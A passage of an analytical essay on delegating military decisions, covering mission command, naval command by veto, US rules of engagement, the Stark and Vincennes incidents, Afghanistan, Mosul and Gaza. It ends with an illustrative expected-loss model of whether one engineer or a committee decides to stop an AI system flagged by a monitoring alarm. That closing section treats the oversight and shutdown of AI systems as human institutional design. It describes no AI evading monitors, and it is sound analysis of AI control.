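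Both rules suit their circumstances. If the captain waits for the radio, the brigade may lose its chance to reach the town, whereas a mistaken move to the ford would probably lose the company a few hours. The US Army therefore tolerates more mistaken actions to have fewer missed ones. Its 1941 operations manual said that officers would be censured more heavily for inaction than for an error of judgement.

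### What mission command needs

Mission command works only if the people and the organisation can support it. Four conditions matter most:

- **Competence.** The captain has to recognise a usable ford and know how to defend it. Commanders are supposed to judge how capable each subordinate is and delegate accordingly, so the same order may be too loose for one unit and too tight for another.
- **Trust.** Subordinates must believe that the commander will back a sound decision that turns out badly. Neighbouring units also have to trust one another, because they will adjust to a change that nobody above them has ordered.
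- **Shared understanding.** People who trained together and use words in the same way need fewer instructions. This understanding fades, and units have to keep talking to maintain it.
- **Tolerance of honest error.** Officers learn judgement by using it, and some of their early decisions will be poor. Commanders are therefore supposed to accept good-faith mistakes in training, where they cost little.

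The last condition conflicts with the way armies assign blame. Under ADP 6-0, a commander who delegates authority remains responsible for everything subordinates do with it. This stops commanders from using delegation to escape blame, but it also gives them a strong reason to interfere, because a subordinate's error may end the commander's own career.

### Command by negation

Navies have a separate mechanism, command by negation, for decisions that cannot wait. A subordinate announces an action and carries it out unless a superior forbids it. Allied navies often call this command by veto. *JP 3-32*, the Joint Chiefs' doctrine for maritime operations, applies it to the defence of a group of ships. The officer in tactical command delegates a job such as air defence to a warfare commander, who must act "without delay" and keep the senior officer informed.

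Captains at sea had long practised something closer to mission command, because nobody could reach them. *Mission Command at Sea and Command by Veto*, an article in the Australian Army's journal, gives the example of Captain Arthur Phillip, whose orders in 1788 were to establish a colony at Botany Bay. He found a better site at Sydney Cove and put the colony there.

During and after the Second World War, radar, aircraft and guided weapons meant that even a captain who was on board could no longer see the whole battle from the bridge or stay awake and informed around the clock. Ships began collecting reports in an operations room, where captains let trained warfare officers make urgent decisions. A captain who was present or listening on a circuit would step in only to change or stop what the officers were doing.

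Suppose a ship detects a missile 24 kilometres away, travelling at 300 metres per second, so that it will arrive in 80 seconds. If identifying it takes 30 seconds, and asking the captain and getting an answer takes another 30, the crew has 20 seconds left to shoot it down. Under command by negation, the warfare officer can start as soon as the missile is identified, which leaves 50 seconds. The captain can still object until the weapon is fired.

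Mission command is most useful when the superior is out of reach. Command by negation mostly covers defensive actions and responses that the crew planned beforehand, and it assumes that the superior is listening. It becomes unreliable when communications fail, because the warfare officer cannot tell whether a silent captain has heard the announcement and approves or has a broken headset. The officer could wait for an acknowledgement, but that would bring back the delay.

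The same arrangement can apply to machines. On Australia's Hobart-class destroyers, the crew can set the Aegis combat system to fire when a threat meets certain conditions, unless a person watching the system intervenes. They can also set it to wait until someone physically approves the launch. In the first case, people do much of the deciding before the battle, when they choose the settings.

The two ideas overlap in practice. Under ADP 6-0, soldiers should also report what they intend to do, where possible, and then do it unless their commander refuses. Conversely, *Mission Command in Networked Forces*, a study by a Japanese defence institute, traces how the US Navy and Air Force brought mission command into their doctrine.

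### Why nuclear release is excluded

A US commander cannot choose nuclear weapons as a method of achieving the intent, because only the president may order their use. Army doctrine allows such exceptions, since commanders keep some decisions entirely to themselves and high risk or legal and ethical doubt is a reason for tighter control.

The main justification for mission command also fails for decisions to use nuclear weapons. The captain at the river should decide because the captain knows more about the bridge than the brigade does. A general deciding whether to use a nuclear weapon may know more than the president about the local battle, but the decision depends at least as much on allies, negotiations with the enemy and what the enemy will do next, and the general may know very little about those. A short statement of intent could not supply that knowledge, since the president's own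 wishes might change from hour to hour.

An army also could not tolerate honest error in the use of nuclear weapons, because nobody can repair a mistaken strike and no officer can develop judgement about such strikes through practice. When a company takes the wrong ford, other units can rescue it, and its captain will do better next time.

Eisenhower's predelegation therefore gave commanders much less freedom than a mission order would, but he still had to rely on something like commander's intent for cases his text did not settle.

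Navies similarly delegate authority over some conventional weapons but not others. According to *Mission Command at Sea and Command by Veto*, a warfare officer may fire defensive missiles but never receives the authority to launch strike weapons such as Tomahawk cruise missiles. A higher headquarters plans and approves the strike. An attack on a target ashore can usually wait for approval, so delegating the decision would add risk and save little time that matters.

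### Laboratory evidence

Experiments can compare centralised and decentralised teams more fairly than military history can. Many have used ELICIT (Experimental Laboratory for the Investigation of Collaboration, Information-sharing, and Trust). The software places people or simulated players in an organisation with a set approach to command, and logs everything they do (Alberts, 2019, *Introduction to ELICIT*).

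The players act as intelligence analysts who must work out who will carry out a fictional terrorist attack, what the target is, and where and when it will happen. In the standard game, 17 players receive 68 pieces of information between them, and no one starts with enough to solve it alone. In a hierarchy, players work in small teams under leaders, with a coordinator above them. In an "Edge" organisation nobody is in charge, and all the players can share information with one another.

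*Hypothesis Testing of Edge Organizations* (Leweling and Nissen, 2007) compared the two kinds of team at the US Naval Postgraduate School. In the preliminary results, Edge teams did better than hierarchies on some tasks and some measures. Both kinds learned at the same rate, but the Edge teams' performance was more volatile. Teams that switched from a hierarchy to an Edge structure did as well as before or better, while those that switched the other way did worse at first and then recovered.

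The volatility of the results matters as much as their average. An army might accept volatile results from hundreds of companies, because the good and bad ones partly cancel out. It would be unwise to accept the same volatility in a decision where a single failure could be disastrous.

In later ELICIT data from several countries, hierarchies and Edge teams worked in surprisingly similar ways, perhaps because the game has a single fixed answer and its hierarchy is artificial. Later experiments that also varied trust had mixed results, and teams with high trust did not necessarily perform well.

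Centralisation can even help a group look for new ideas. In a 1,620-person experiment on a different platform, *The benefits of network centralization for collective intelligence in exploration/exploitation problems* found that centralised networks did better when an established solution had stopped being correct. The people at the centre acted as a bottleneck, which kept those at the edges from copying one another too soon. This is a problem for the usual argument for mission command, which treats a changed situation as the best reason to decentralise.

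None of these experiments tests mission command. ELICIT players share information to solve a puzzle, but they do not depart from a superior's orders under fire, and a wrong answer hurts nobody. The results support the narrower conclusion that the best structure depends on the task. Leweling and Nissen also describe earlier computer simulations in which more competent members improved both hierarchies and Edge organisations. Some of the success that armies credit to mission command may therefore come from the training it requires.

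### Ukraine and Russia since 2022

The first weeks of Russia's invasion of Ukraine suggest that command style mattered, but can't show how much. Russian columns stalled on the roads towards Kyiv while small Ukrainian units ambushed them, and many observers credited Ukraine's junior commanders with an initiative that the Russians lacked. But the Ukrainians were defending ground they knew and had Western intelligence, while the Russian plan had assumed weak resistance. Both armies had also inherited centralised Soviet habits, so neither is a pure example of mission command or centralised command.

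As the war has gone on, cheap drones have left units in both armies less time to react before the enemy sees and attacks them. The U.S. Army's *How the Army Fights* (2026), which draws on current wars, warns that constant observation and deadlier weapons "compress decision time". This strengthens the case for letting the nearest officer decide. But the same drones send live video to headquarters, where a senior officer can watch a single squad and is tempted to direct it.

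### Do armies practise what they publish?

Critics argue that armies praise mission command but still supervise closely. General Stephen Townsend and two fellow US Army officers, quoted in War Room, the Army War College's online journal, wrote in 2019 that "garrison bureaucracy" was often at odds with the doctrine. Students at the college had also identified excessive paperwork and procedure at home bases as an obstacle to mission command. Officers who need approval for routine matters in peacetime get little practice at making decisions.

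Better communications seem to make this worse, at least when they mainly inform headquarters. Berntsen and colleagues scored the technologies, doctrines and operations of American forces from 1989 to 1993 as −1, 0 or +1, according to whether they hindered or helped mission command. Tools for soldiers in the field, such as satellite navigation and night-vision equipment, mostly helped. Wider networks tended to weaken trust between levels of command. Radar aircraft gave senior officers a nearly live view of the enemy that their subordinates might not share, and better radios made superiors expect quick answers. The scores depend on the researchers' judgement, but the pattern resembles what Sigg found in German divisions that had better radios 50 years earlier.

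The Army is overhauling how it makes decisions and passes orders, under a programme called Next Generation Command and Control. *The Army's Command-and-Control Reboot*, a podcast by McFarlane, Ellis and Evans (2026), discusses the programme; McFarlane, a lieutenant general, is one of the programme's architects. Whether the new system helps or harms mission command will depend partly on who receives the information and what they are allowed to do with it.

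Defenders of mission command reply that headquarters cannot count on its communication links. An enemy can jam them, and ships and submarines often keep radio silence to avoid detection. Even a good link may be too slow. In ballistic missile defence, a headquarters ashore can tell a ship where to look but cannot control the shot in time. Others think technology can help the subordinate as much as the superior. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* proposes using AI to condense battlefield information while front-line commanders keep their autonomy.

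Defenders can also point out that the doctrine sometimes calls for close control. Under ADP 6-0, a river crossing or an air assault may need it because many units have to act in exact sequence.

These replies show that armies will still need mission command, but not that they will be able to use it. If communications fail in war, officers will have to rely on judgement and trust built beforehand, and constant supervision prevents them from building either. Under ADP 6-0, subordinates are therefore supposed to practise initiative in garrison and in training. Commanders who can see everything their subordinates do will have to let some of them make mistakes that a call could have prevented.

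## Rules of engagement: written conditions for using force

Officers under mission command choose how to reach an aim, but rules of engagement usually determine when they may shoot. *Rules of Engagement*, a chapter of the *Operational Law Handbook*, explains why governments write them. The rules help keep a local clash from escalating and keep troops within the law, though they are often stricter than the law. Like Eisenhower's nuclear instructions, they also let commanders follow national policy when they cannot reach their superiors.

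### How the US standing rules work

The US standing rules date from June 2005 and were still in force when the handbook came out in 2020. The Department of Defense (2023) released a copy with many passages blacked out in response to a freedom of information request. The rules cover American forces abroad and the air and sea defence of the United States.

The rules begin with self-defence. A unit commander always has "the inherent right and obligation" to defend the unit and other American forces nearby. Superiors can restrict how the commander carries out a mission, but they cannot remove this right. Because self-defence is also an obligation, a commander can be at fault for holding fire. The commander may, however, limit individual soldiers' right to fire in their own defence.

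The rules permit self-defence in response to a hostile act or hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or people and property they have orders to protect. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force against any of them. Both definitions also cover force that would stop American troops from doing their job. The hardest word to apply is "imminent", which under the rules "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous". People at any level may judge whether an attack is imminent from the facts they have at the time.

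Once a threat exists, troops should give a warning and a chance to withdraw if there is time. They may use force only while the threat continues. They may use more force than the attacker did, but only as much, and for only as long, as a decisive response requires.

These tests no longer apply once someone with the proper authority has declared a force hostile. American troops may then attack its members because they belong to it, whatever they are doing, unless they have surrendered or are unable to fight because of wounds or sickness. The rules limit who can make this declaration, but the government has withheld the passage that specifies who can.

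For missions other than self-defence, commanders may use any lawful weapon or tactic unless a higher authority has restricted it or reserved the decision. Numbered "supplemental measures" adjust this default.

| Measures | Who decides | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| 001–099 | The secretary of defense or the president | Permit something otherwise off limits |
| 100–199 | Combatant commanders, unless the secretary withholds the power | Permit something otherwise off limits |
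| 200 and above | Subordinate commanders, unless a superior withholds the power | Restrict something otherwise allowed |

In a sample message in the rules, the commander of a task force in a high-crime area asks the combatant command for authority to use riot control agents, including pepper spray, to protect people and buildings. But within the Defense Department, only the secretary may approve an operation to stop and search ships at sea.

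Subordinates can always make the rules stricter, but they must notify the secretary if they restrict something the secretary has approved. This lets the secretary find out if cautious officers have given their troops less freedom than intended.

The default matters most when a commander cannot reach headquarters. Abroad, the commander may still use most weapons. For many duties inside the United States the default is reversed, and commanders need the secretary's approval for any weapon or tactic the rules do not list. A commander who loses contact there has fewer options, which makes sense where the people nearby are mostly American civilians.

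### An aircraft that does not answer

Suppose an American destroyer is in international waters in peacetime. Its radar picks up an aircraft 40 nautical miles away, flying straight at the ship at 480 knots. The aircraft will be overhead in five minutes, and it does not answer the radio.

The captain first needs to know whether the aircraft belongs to a force that the United States has declared hostile. As far as anyone can tell, it doesn't. It also hasn't attacked, so the captain may fire only if it shows hostile intent.

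The crew must try to identify the aircraft by any means available, such as its flight plan, its track or the coded reply from its transponder. If possible, a fighter should go and look, without startling the people on board. The captain should also consider innocent explanations. The aircraft might be an airliner, or its crew might be lost, in distress, defecting or under the control of hijackers. Nearly all of these could explain why the aircraft doesn't answer.

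The rules list signs of hostile intent, but the public version omits these lists. It does include a warning that no list "will, in all cases, define hostile intent".

How long the captain can wait depends on what the aircraft might be carrying. If the worst possibility is a missile with a range of 13 miles, the ship has about 3 minutes and 20 seconds before the aircraft can fire, but if the range is 38 miles, the ship has only 15 seconds. A captain who always assumed the longer range would have to treat many harmless aircraft as threats.

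If the aircraft turns away after a warning, the threat has probably ended and so has the permission to fire. If it keeps coming, the captain must decide whether an attack is imminent and, if so, may fire without asking anyone. The rules specify who decides and by what test, but two careful captains could apply that test to the same aircraft and reach opposite conclusions. Two American ships faced this problem in the Persian Gulf in 1987 and 1988, during the Iran-Iraq War.

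### USS Stark, 17 May 1987

The frigate USS Stark was on patrol when an Iraqi Mirage fighter hit it with two Exocet missiles, killing 37 sailors. The ship never fired a weapon. Iraq was hunting ships trading with Iran and apparently attacked the Stark by mistake.

The rules then in force would have allowed the crew to defend the ship before the first missile hit. As quoted in the Navy's investigation (Department of the Navy, 2018, released with redactions), they gave a commander the right and the responsibility to protect the ship against an "imminent threat of attack" and stated, "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." Staff officers had told the crew that a deliberate attack was unlikely but an indiscriminate one was a serious danger.

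The crew also knew what was coming. An American radar aircraft had identified the plane as Iraqi, and another ship kept reporting that it was flying the pattern Iraq used to attack shipping. At about 20:15 the captain, Glenn Brindel, told the tactical action officer, who ran the ship's combat information centre, to keep a close eye on it. The investigation reconstructs what followed:

- **21:02.** A petty officer tells the tactical action officer that the plane will pass within four miles.
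- **21:03.** The plane is 43 miles away. The petty officer asks to send the standard warning, and the tactical action officer answers, "No, wait."
- **21:05.** The plane turns towards the ship from about 32 miles. Nobody in the centre notices.
- **21:07.** The plane fires its first missile. The tactical action officer sees that it has changed course, sends for the captain and orders a warning.
- **21:08.** The plane fires again. The ship sends two warnings, neither in the required wording.
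- **21:09.** Both missiles hit.

The tactical action officer had expected the plane to fly past, as Iraqi planes usually did. The crew were preparing to write the report that the rules required after a ship warned an aircraft. The technician who operated the fire control radar and the close-range gun had gone to the toilet. The executive officer, the ship's second in command, had come in on other business and did not find out what was happening.

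Shooting down the plane at 21:03 would have been hard to justify, because Iraq was not an enemy and a mistaken shot would have caused a crisis. But the crew had options short of firing. The rules called for a series of steps and told crews not to "stop after just one". The officer could have sent the warning, called the captain, filled the empty seats, turned the ship to bring its weapons to bear or locked a radar on to the plane. None of these steps would have had serious consequences if the plane had been harmless. Warning it at 21:03 would have left about four minutes for an answer before the first launch.

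The Navy and a committee of the House of Representatives held separate inquiries. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* considers the Navy's more authoritative because it cross-examined all the participants, while the committee interviewed only enlisted sailors. A Navy review recommended courts-martial for Brindel and the tactical action officer, Lieutenant Basil Moncrief, on charges of neglecting the ship's readiness. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers*, the Navy reprimanded them instead, and both left the service.

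The Navy also changed the rules. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, later wrote that the revised version clarified commanders' authority to act on hostile intent. It stressed that they did not have to be shot at before responding. The old rules had already permitted this, so the revision mostly changed the emphasis.

### USS Vincennes, 3 July 1988

Fourteen months later the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled passenger flight to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) used the ship's data tapes, so its timings are unusually reliable.

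Iranian gunboats had fired on Vincennes's helicopter that morning, and the ship began shooting at them at 06:43 Greenwich time. Four minutes later Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighters also used. The airliner was late and flying straight towards the ship.

At about 06:50 the crew picked up a single transponder signal that they associated with Iranian F-14s. It may have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because the equipment was still set to receive signals from that area and unusual weather could have carried the signal further than normal. The signal never returned, but the crew kept the label "F-14". One officer suggested that the plane might be an airliner. A sailor checked the flight schedule and found no matching flight. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this partly to poor light, a time-zone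 change and the flight's late departure.

At 06:51, with the plane 28 miles away, the captain, Will Rogers, told his superiors that he meant to fire at 20 miles unless the plane turned back. They agreed, but told him to warn it first. At 20 miles he held his fire. By then one of the ship's guns had jammed, and a sharp turn at high speed to use the other made the ship lean heavily. The plane's crew did not answer repeated warnings on the military and international distress frequencies.

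In the last minute before Rogers fired, an operator began reporting that the plane was descending, eventually shouting it. The plane was climbing steadily, as the screen in front of him would have shown. The officer advising Rogers on air defence passed the report on without checking his own screen, and the large displays Rogers was watching could not show altitude. Rogers turned the firing key at 06:54:05, and the missiles hit the airliner eight miles away at 13,500 feet.

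General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, calculated that Rogers had known about the aircraft for about four minutes and had less than one minute to make the final decision. Crist endorsed a Navy medical team's theory of "scenario fulfilment", in which people who expect an attack misread information that doesn't fit. The crew had reason to expect an attack, because Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas and intelligence officers had warned of an attack over the Fourth of July weekend.

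Crist thought the report that the airliner was descending might have been "pivotal". Crowe doubted it, since an attacker could have struck from the airliner's actual altitude. He also thought the F-14 label made little difference, because without it the plane would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way.

If Crowe was right, a written instruction may have mattered more than either mistake. The regional task force had told its ships to label all aircraft from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", which Crist ordered corrected after the disaster. Bandar Abbas was also a civilian airport, so every airliner leaving it started out as a presumed enemy. A crew that could not hear the warnings, or did not realise they were meant for its plane, had no easy way to change that label.

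The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported that investigators faulted the air defence adviser for not verifying what he passed on. Crowe concluded that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had, and said Iran bore the main responsibility because it had let an airliner fly into a gunfight.

### What the second crew learned from the first

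| | USS Stark | USS Vincennes |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft | An Iraqi fighter, correctly identified | An airliner, taken for an Iranian fighter |
| What the crew expected | It would fly past | It would attack |
| Time available | 11 minutes from first detection to the second hit | 7 minutes from detection to the decision to fire |
| Warnings | Two, both after the first missile launch | Several, starting five minutes before firing |
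| Deaths | 37 sailors | 290 passengers and crew |
| Result for the captain | Reprimand and departure from the Navy | Cleared |

The Navy may have overcorrected between the Stark's failure to defend itself and the Vincennes's mistaken decision to fire. The investigation gives some support for this. Crews of newly arrived ships learned about the earlier attacks and their duty to defend themselves early, and Crowe wrote that these thoughts were "constantly on the minds" of every crew in the Gulf. An officer who compared the two captains could also reasonably have concluded that firing by mistake was less risky for a career than wrongly holding fire, although the Stark charges concerned the ship's readiness rather than the decision to hold fire.

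But the revised rules don't fully explain what happened. The old rules also allowed a captain to fire if he believed an enemy fighter was diving at his ship. Rogers also waited past the 20-mile point at which his superiors had agreed he could shoot, which suggests he was not eager to fire. Both crews had enough information to decide correctly, but each trusted its expectation of what the aircraft would do and failed to check it against a screen.

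Asking a superior did not help Vincennes either. The task force headquarters approved the attack because the ship had reported that the aircraft was an F-14. In Iraq in 2007, an American helicopter crew asked permission to fire at men who seemed to have rifles and a grenade launcher. The officer on the radio gave permission after confirming that no American troops were nearby. Twelve civilians died, including two people from the Reuters news agency whose cameras the crew had mistaken for weapons. A superior's approval is a useful check if the superior has other information or time to question the report, but otherwise it mostly repeats the first person's mistake with more authority.

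### Hostile intent in Afghanistan

Soldiers in Afghanistan had to make the same judgement about people on foot, often many times a day. *When Looks Could Kill* (Gaston, 2017) compares how American, British, French and German troops did it, based on more than 75 interviews with soldiers, military lawyers and observers.

The Americans had the broadest rules. Their basic right of self-defence includes using force against hostile intent. The other three countries treated this as a separate permission, which commanders could withhold, and took "imminent" to mean immediate. American troops were therefore readier to fire on a man digging by a road, who might be planting a bomb, or on someone watching them and talking on a phone. In areas of heavy fighting, some American units relied on self-defence nearly every time they fired.

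Some of these judgements were wrong. Four women were cutting grass on a hilltop when a platoon commander mistook their sickles for weapons, and his unit fired an anti-tank missile at them. American marines shot an unarmed man crossing a river with a yellow fuel can because bomb makers used such cans. He had no bomb materials. One investigator of possible war crimes called the American use of hostile intent "one of the main drivers" of civilian casualties in 2011 and 2012. An army study attributed the vast majority of civilian casualties to self-defence situations.

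Defenders of broad rules have serious arguments. A bomber may look like a farmer until the bomb goes off, and a soldier who waits for certainty may die. A British soldier told Gaston that narrow rules meant "a much higher risk of guys going home in bodybags". Clear limits can also help the enemy. Taliban fighters learned that some foreign troops could not fire on an unarmed man, so they would shoot and then drop their weapons. Narrow rules do not always protect civilians, either. A human rights investigator described armed gangs in the Central African Republic who knew that French troops could hardly intervene, and threw pieces of their victims' flesh at the troops.

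Critics reply that broad rules let soldiers treat ordinary behaviour as a threat, and that investigators then struggle to hold anyone responsible because the test depends so heavily on what the soldier perceived. Civilian deaths also angered Afghans and helped the Taliban recruit.

That harm led commanders to tighten control. From July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, who led the NATO force, issued directives that limited air strikes in populated areas and changed how troops carried out night raids. The United Nations mission in Afghanistan counted 596 civilian deaths caused by the government and its allies in 2009, down from 828 the year before, even though foreign troop numbers were rising. But the fall cannot be credited to the directives alone, because they covered only half the year and McChrystal was also shifting the whole strategy towards protecting the population.

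The directives restricted offensive force, but no directive could take away an American unit's right of self-defence, which included the right to respond to hostile intent. Gaston thinks the directives may have led troops to rely more on self-defence. If a superior restricts only one basis for a decision, subordinates may use another.

Experience helped troops judge hostility in situations where rules could not. An American military lawyer recalled that at first perhaps a third of people would have thought a man digging beside a road at night was hostile, but that later nobody did. Troops had by then learned more about local life, such as that farmers in Iraq dug at night to avoid the heat.

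Gaston's comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rules. American troops often served longer tours in more violent areas, and they had more intercepted phone calls to confirm a suspicion, so their readiness to fire could reflect stress or better intelligence as well as broader rules. The interviews show how soldiers understood those rules, but not how many deaths a narrower definition would have prevented.

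### Mosul and Gaza: moving approval down

Self-defence needs no approval from above. Planned air strikes usually do, and in two recent campaigns commanders moved that approval down the chain.

In December 2016, two months into the battle to retake Mosul from the Islamic State, Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend of the American-led coalition let more of the officers advising Iraqi units in the field approve air strikes. Requests had previously gone through a headquarters in Baghdad, and Iraqi troops were taking heavy losses while they waited for support. The coalition maintained that its standards for protecting civilians had not changed.

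On 17 March 2017 an American aircraft dropped a 500-pound bomb on a building in western Mosul to kill two snipers. The building collapsed, and the Pentagon's investigation found that at least 105 civilians had died. It concluded that the bomb had set off explosives the Islamic State had put there. The Associated Press later estimated that between 9,000 and 11,000 civilians died in the whole battle for Mosul. Coalition or Iraqi bombardment killed about a third of them.

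The fighting changed at about the same time as the approval level. In February it moved into western Mosul, where the streets were narrower and the population denser, and the Islamic State kept civilians from leaving. More people would probably have died there even under the old system. Officers at a headquarters in Baghdad might have asked what else was in the building, but they would not necessarily have known about the explosives or the people sheltering inside.

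Israel made a larger change on 7 October 2023, hours after Hamas attacked from Gaza, killing about 1,200 people and taking some 250 hostages. *The New York Times* reported in December 2024 that an order that afternoon gave mid-ranking officers authority to strike thousands of fighters and sites that had not been a priority before, and to risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. In earlier wars, officers often had to show that a strike would hurt no civilians, and could rarely risk killing 10 or more.

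Israel fired nearly 30,000 munitions into Gaza in the first seven weeks of the war. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, counted at least 5,139 civilians killed there in October 2023. Israel tightened some of the limits from November, though they remained looser than before the war.

The Israeli military acknowledged that its rules had changed, but told the newspaper that its forces had followed the law and that no earlier conflict was comparable. Its defenders point out that Hamas fights from among civilians and that Israeli commanders feared further attacks. Critics answer that a standing allowance of 20 deaths makes it too easy to stop asking whether a particular target justifies those deaths.

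The Israeli order is a poor test of delegation, because it changed who could approve a strike, which targets they could choose and how many civilians they could put at risk. If senior officers had kept the approval but applied the same limit on civilian risk, a great many civilians might still have died. But they would probably have approved fewer strikes, if only because there were fewer of them. A slow approval process limits the number of strikes even when senior officers rarely refuse one, and this limit disappears when hundreds of officers can approve strikes at once.

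### American changes since 2025

The United States has moved towards looser control. In February 2025 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, signed a directive that eased limits on air strikes and special operations raids outside conventional battlefields and gave commanders more say over targets. In September he told senior officers that American forces would no longer fight with "stupid rules of engagement".

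An article in the *Marine Corps Gazette*, the Marines' professional journal, argued the same year that the current system of delegation is too slow. The argument is most convincing for targets that appear briefly, such as a mobile missile launcher that will be gone in minutes, because they may leave before a distant headquarters answers a request to fire. It is less convincing for a raid or strike that planners have prepared for days, and it does not apply to a unit under attack, which already needs no permission to fire back.

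## When delegation lowers expected harm: a worked model

A quick decision on the spot is worth its extra errors only if delay would do more harm than those errors. A small model can show how harmful delay must be, using illustrative numbers that do not describe any real organisation.

Suppose a monitoring program raises an alarm about a running AI system, and someone has to decide whether to stop it. The engineer on duty can decide in half an hour. A committee at headquarters takes a day but makes fewer errors. Occasionally the engineer cannot reach the committee, and then the system keeps running.

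The expected loss from an alarm is the average harm over many alarms of the same kind:

**Expected loss = q[mL + (1 − m)ht] + (1 − q)fW**

The alarm is real with probability q. If it is real, the decider either misses the threat, with probability m, which causes harm L, or acts after t hours, each of which adds harm h. If the alarm is false, the decider acts on it anyway with probability f, which causes harm W.

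Assume that one alarm in ten is real (q = 0.1), that a threat nobody stops does 1,000 units of harm (L), and that each hour of delay does 10 (h). The two deciders differ as follows:

| | Engineer | Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of missing a real threat (m) | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Chance of acting on a false alarm (f) | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Hours to decide (t) | 0.5 | 24 |
| Chance of being unreachable (u) | 0 | 0.05 |

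The engineer's expected loss is 0.1 × (0.2 × 1,000 + 0.8 × 10 × 0.5), or 20.4, plus 0.27W for mistaken stops. The committee's is 31.6 + 0.09W when the engineer can reach it, and about two-thirds of the 31.6 comes from the day's delay. One time in twenty, the engineer can't reach the committee, and the expected loss from doing nothing is 100. The overall expected loss from leaving every decision to the committee is therefore 35.02 + 0.0855W.

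### Three rules compared

A third rule lets the engineer decide only when the committee is out of reach, much as Eisenhower's instructions did for his commanders.

| Rule | Expected loss | W = 10 | W = 150 | W = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer decides | 20.4 + 0.27W | 23.1 | 60.9 | 155.4 |
| Engineer decides only if the committee is unreachable | 31.04 + 0.099W | 32.0 | 45.9 | 80.5 |
| Committee decides | 35.02 + 0.0855W | 35.9 | 47.8 | 77.8 |

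If the harm from a mistaken stop is below about 62, the engineer should decide. Between 62 and about 295, the conditional rule is best. Above 295, the committee should make every decision, even though some real threats will then go unanswered. Above about 760, ignoring such alarms would do less harm, so nobody should act on them until the evidence improves.

The chance of an outage does not affect the thresholds at 62 and 295, because during an outage the choice is always between the engineer's judgement and doing nothing. At a W of 295, the two have equal expected harm. But this assumes that outages are no more common during a real threat than at other times. If half of all alarms during an outage were real, the engineer should act alone up to a W of about 2,650. Eisenhower's instructions similarly treated an outage as evidence of an attack. The daily outages that Ellsberg reported in the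 Pacific would have undermined that inference.

A faster committee would weaken the case for delegation. If it could answer within about eleven and a half hours, the engineer should leave the decision to the committee whenever it could be reached, however little harm a mistaken stop would do.

### A pause and a nuclear launch

If staff can pause a system and restart it an hour later, a mistaken pause wastes some computing time and annoys some users. W is then small, and expected harm in the model is lower if the engineer decides. A mistaken nuclear strike could start the war it was meant to answer, so W is at least as large as L, and expected harm is lower if the centre decides or nobody acts. Retaliating also does not save cities already under attack, so much of the harm in L would happen anyway. The main argument for predelegating retaliation is that it deters attacks, but a model of single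 alarms leaves deterrence out.

The share of nuclear alarms that are real is also much lower than one in ten. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation’s Missile Attack Warning System*, counted the conferences that American command posts held about warning data between January 1979 and June 1980. There were 3,703 routine conferences and 147 about possible threats to North America. Four times the command posts went on to a conference with more senior officers, but they never convened the one that would have included the president. If one in fifty possible threats had been a real attack, the chance of seeing none in 147 would have been only about 5 per cent. Setting q at 0.02 lowers the threshold from 295 to about 54.

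Strategic Air Command already treated reversible and irreversible steps differently. At 2:26 on the morning of 3 June 1980, its display showed two missiles coming from submarines, and then more. The duty controller ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. He could do this on his own authority, but sending the bombers to attack would have taken many more steps under senior civilian and military leaders. Hart and Goldwater thought starting the engines was prudent, because bombers would have only minutes to escape a real attack. Still, a check that takes seconds is usually worth making, even before a step that does little harm if the warning is false. The Air Force afterwards told duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare the warning with data straight from the sensors before alerting crews.

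A step that looks reversible may still do a lot of harm if other people react to it. During an earlier false alarm, on 9 November 1979, ten fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, without him on board. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wrote to President Jimmy Carter that the episode was "fraught with a tremendous danger". According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), journalists later asked whether Soviet officers who saw an American alert might raise their own, and a US defence official would not rule out such a chain reaction. W has to include the harm that such reactions could cause.

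### Seven people with the same power

The example so far has only one engineer who can act. Eisenhower expected six or seven commanders to read his instructions. If each of seven has an independent 1 per cent chance of using a weapon by mistake, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99⁷, or 6.8 per cent. If two must agree, as under the two-person rule, the chance that a given pair uses a weapon by mistake is 0.01 per cent. If any two of the seven could act together, the 21 possible pairs would raise that chance to about 0.2 per cent.

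The same arithmetic applies to stopping an AI system. If any one of seven people may stop it, and each independently does so on 5 per cent of false alarms, the system will stop on 30 per cent of them.

That may still be worth accepting. Suppose all seven holders see every alarm and each independently misses a fifth of real threats. All seven would almost never miss the same one. Leaving delay aside, seven holders then cause less expected harm than one as long as a false stop does less than about 88 units of harm.

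Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, studied this trade-off for organisations that choose which projects to accept. In a hierarchy, everyone must approve a project, so if each of n people approves with chance p, the project is accepted with chance pⁿ. In a polyarchy, one approval is enough, so the chance is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Hierarchies therefore accept fewer bad projects but reject more good ones. If any of seven people can stop a system, they form a polyarchy for stopping it and a hierarchy for letting it run, because it keeps running only if all seven leave it alone.

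A committee can set its threshold anywhere between these extremes. Sah and Stiglitz show that it should require more votes when bad projects are more common or do more damage. In the example, requiring two votes out of seven cuts false stops from 30 per cent to about 4 per cent, and the group still catches nearly every real threat. But someone has to find the second vote, and if W is 10, the search is no longer worthwhile once it takes a little over two hours. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), a paper on combining human and machine decisions, similarly notes that intermediate structures can balance the two errors in ways the extremes cannot, but have to consult more people.

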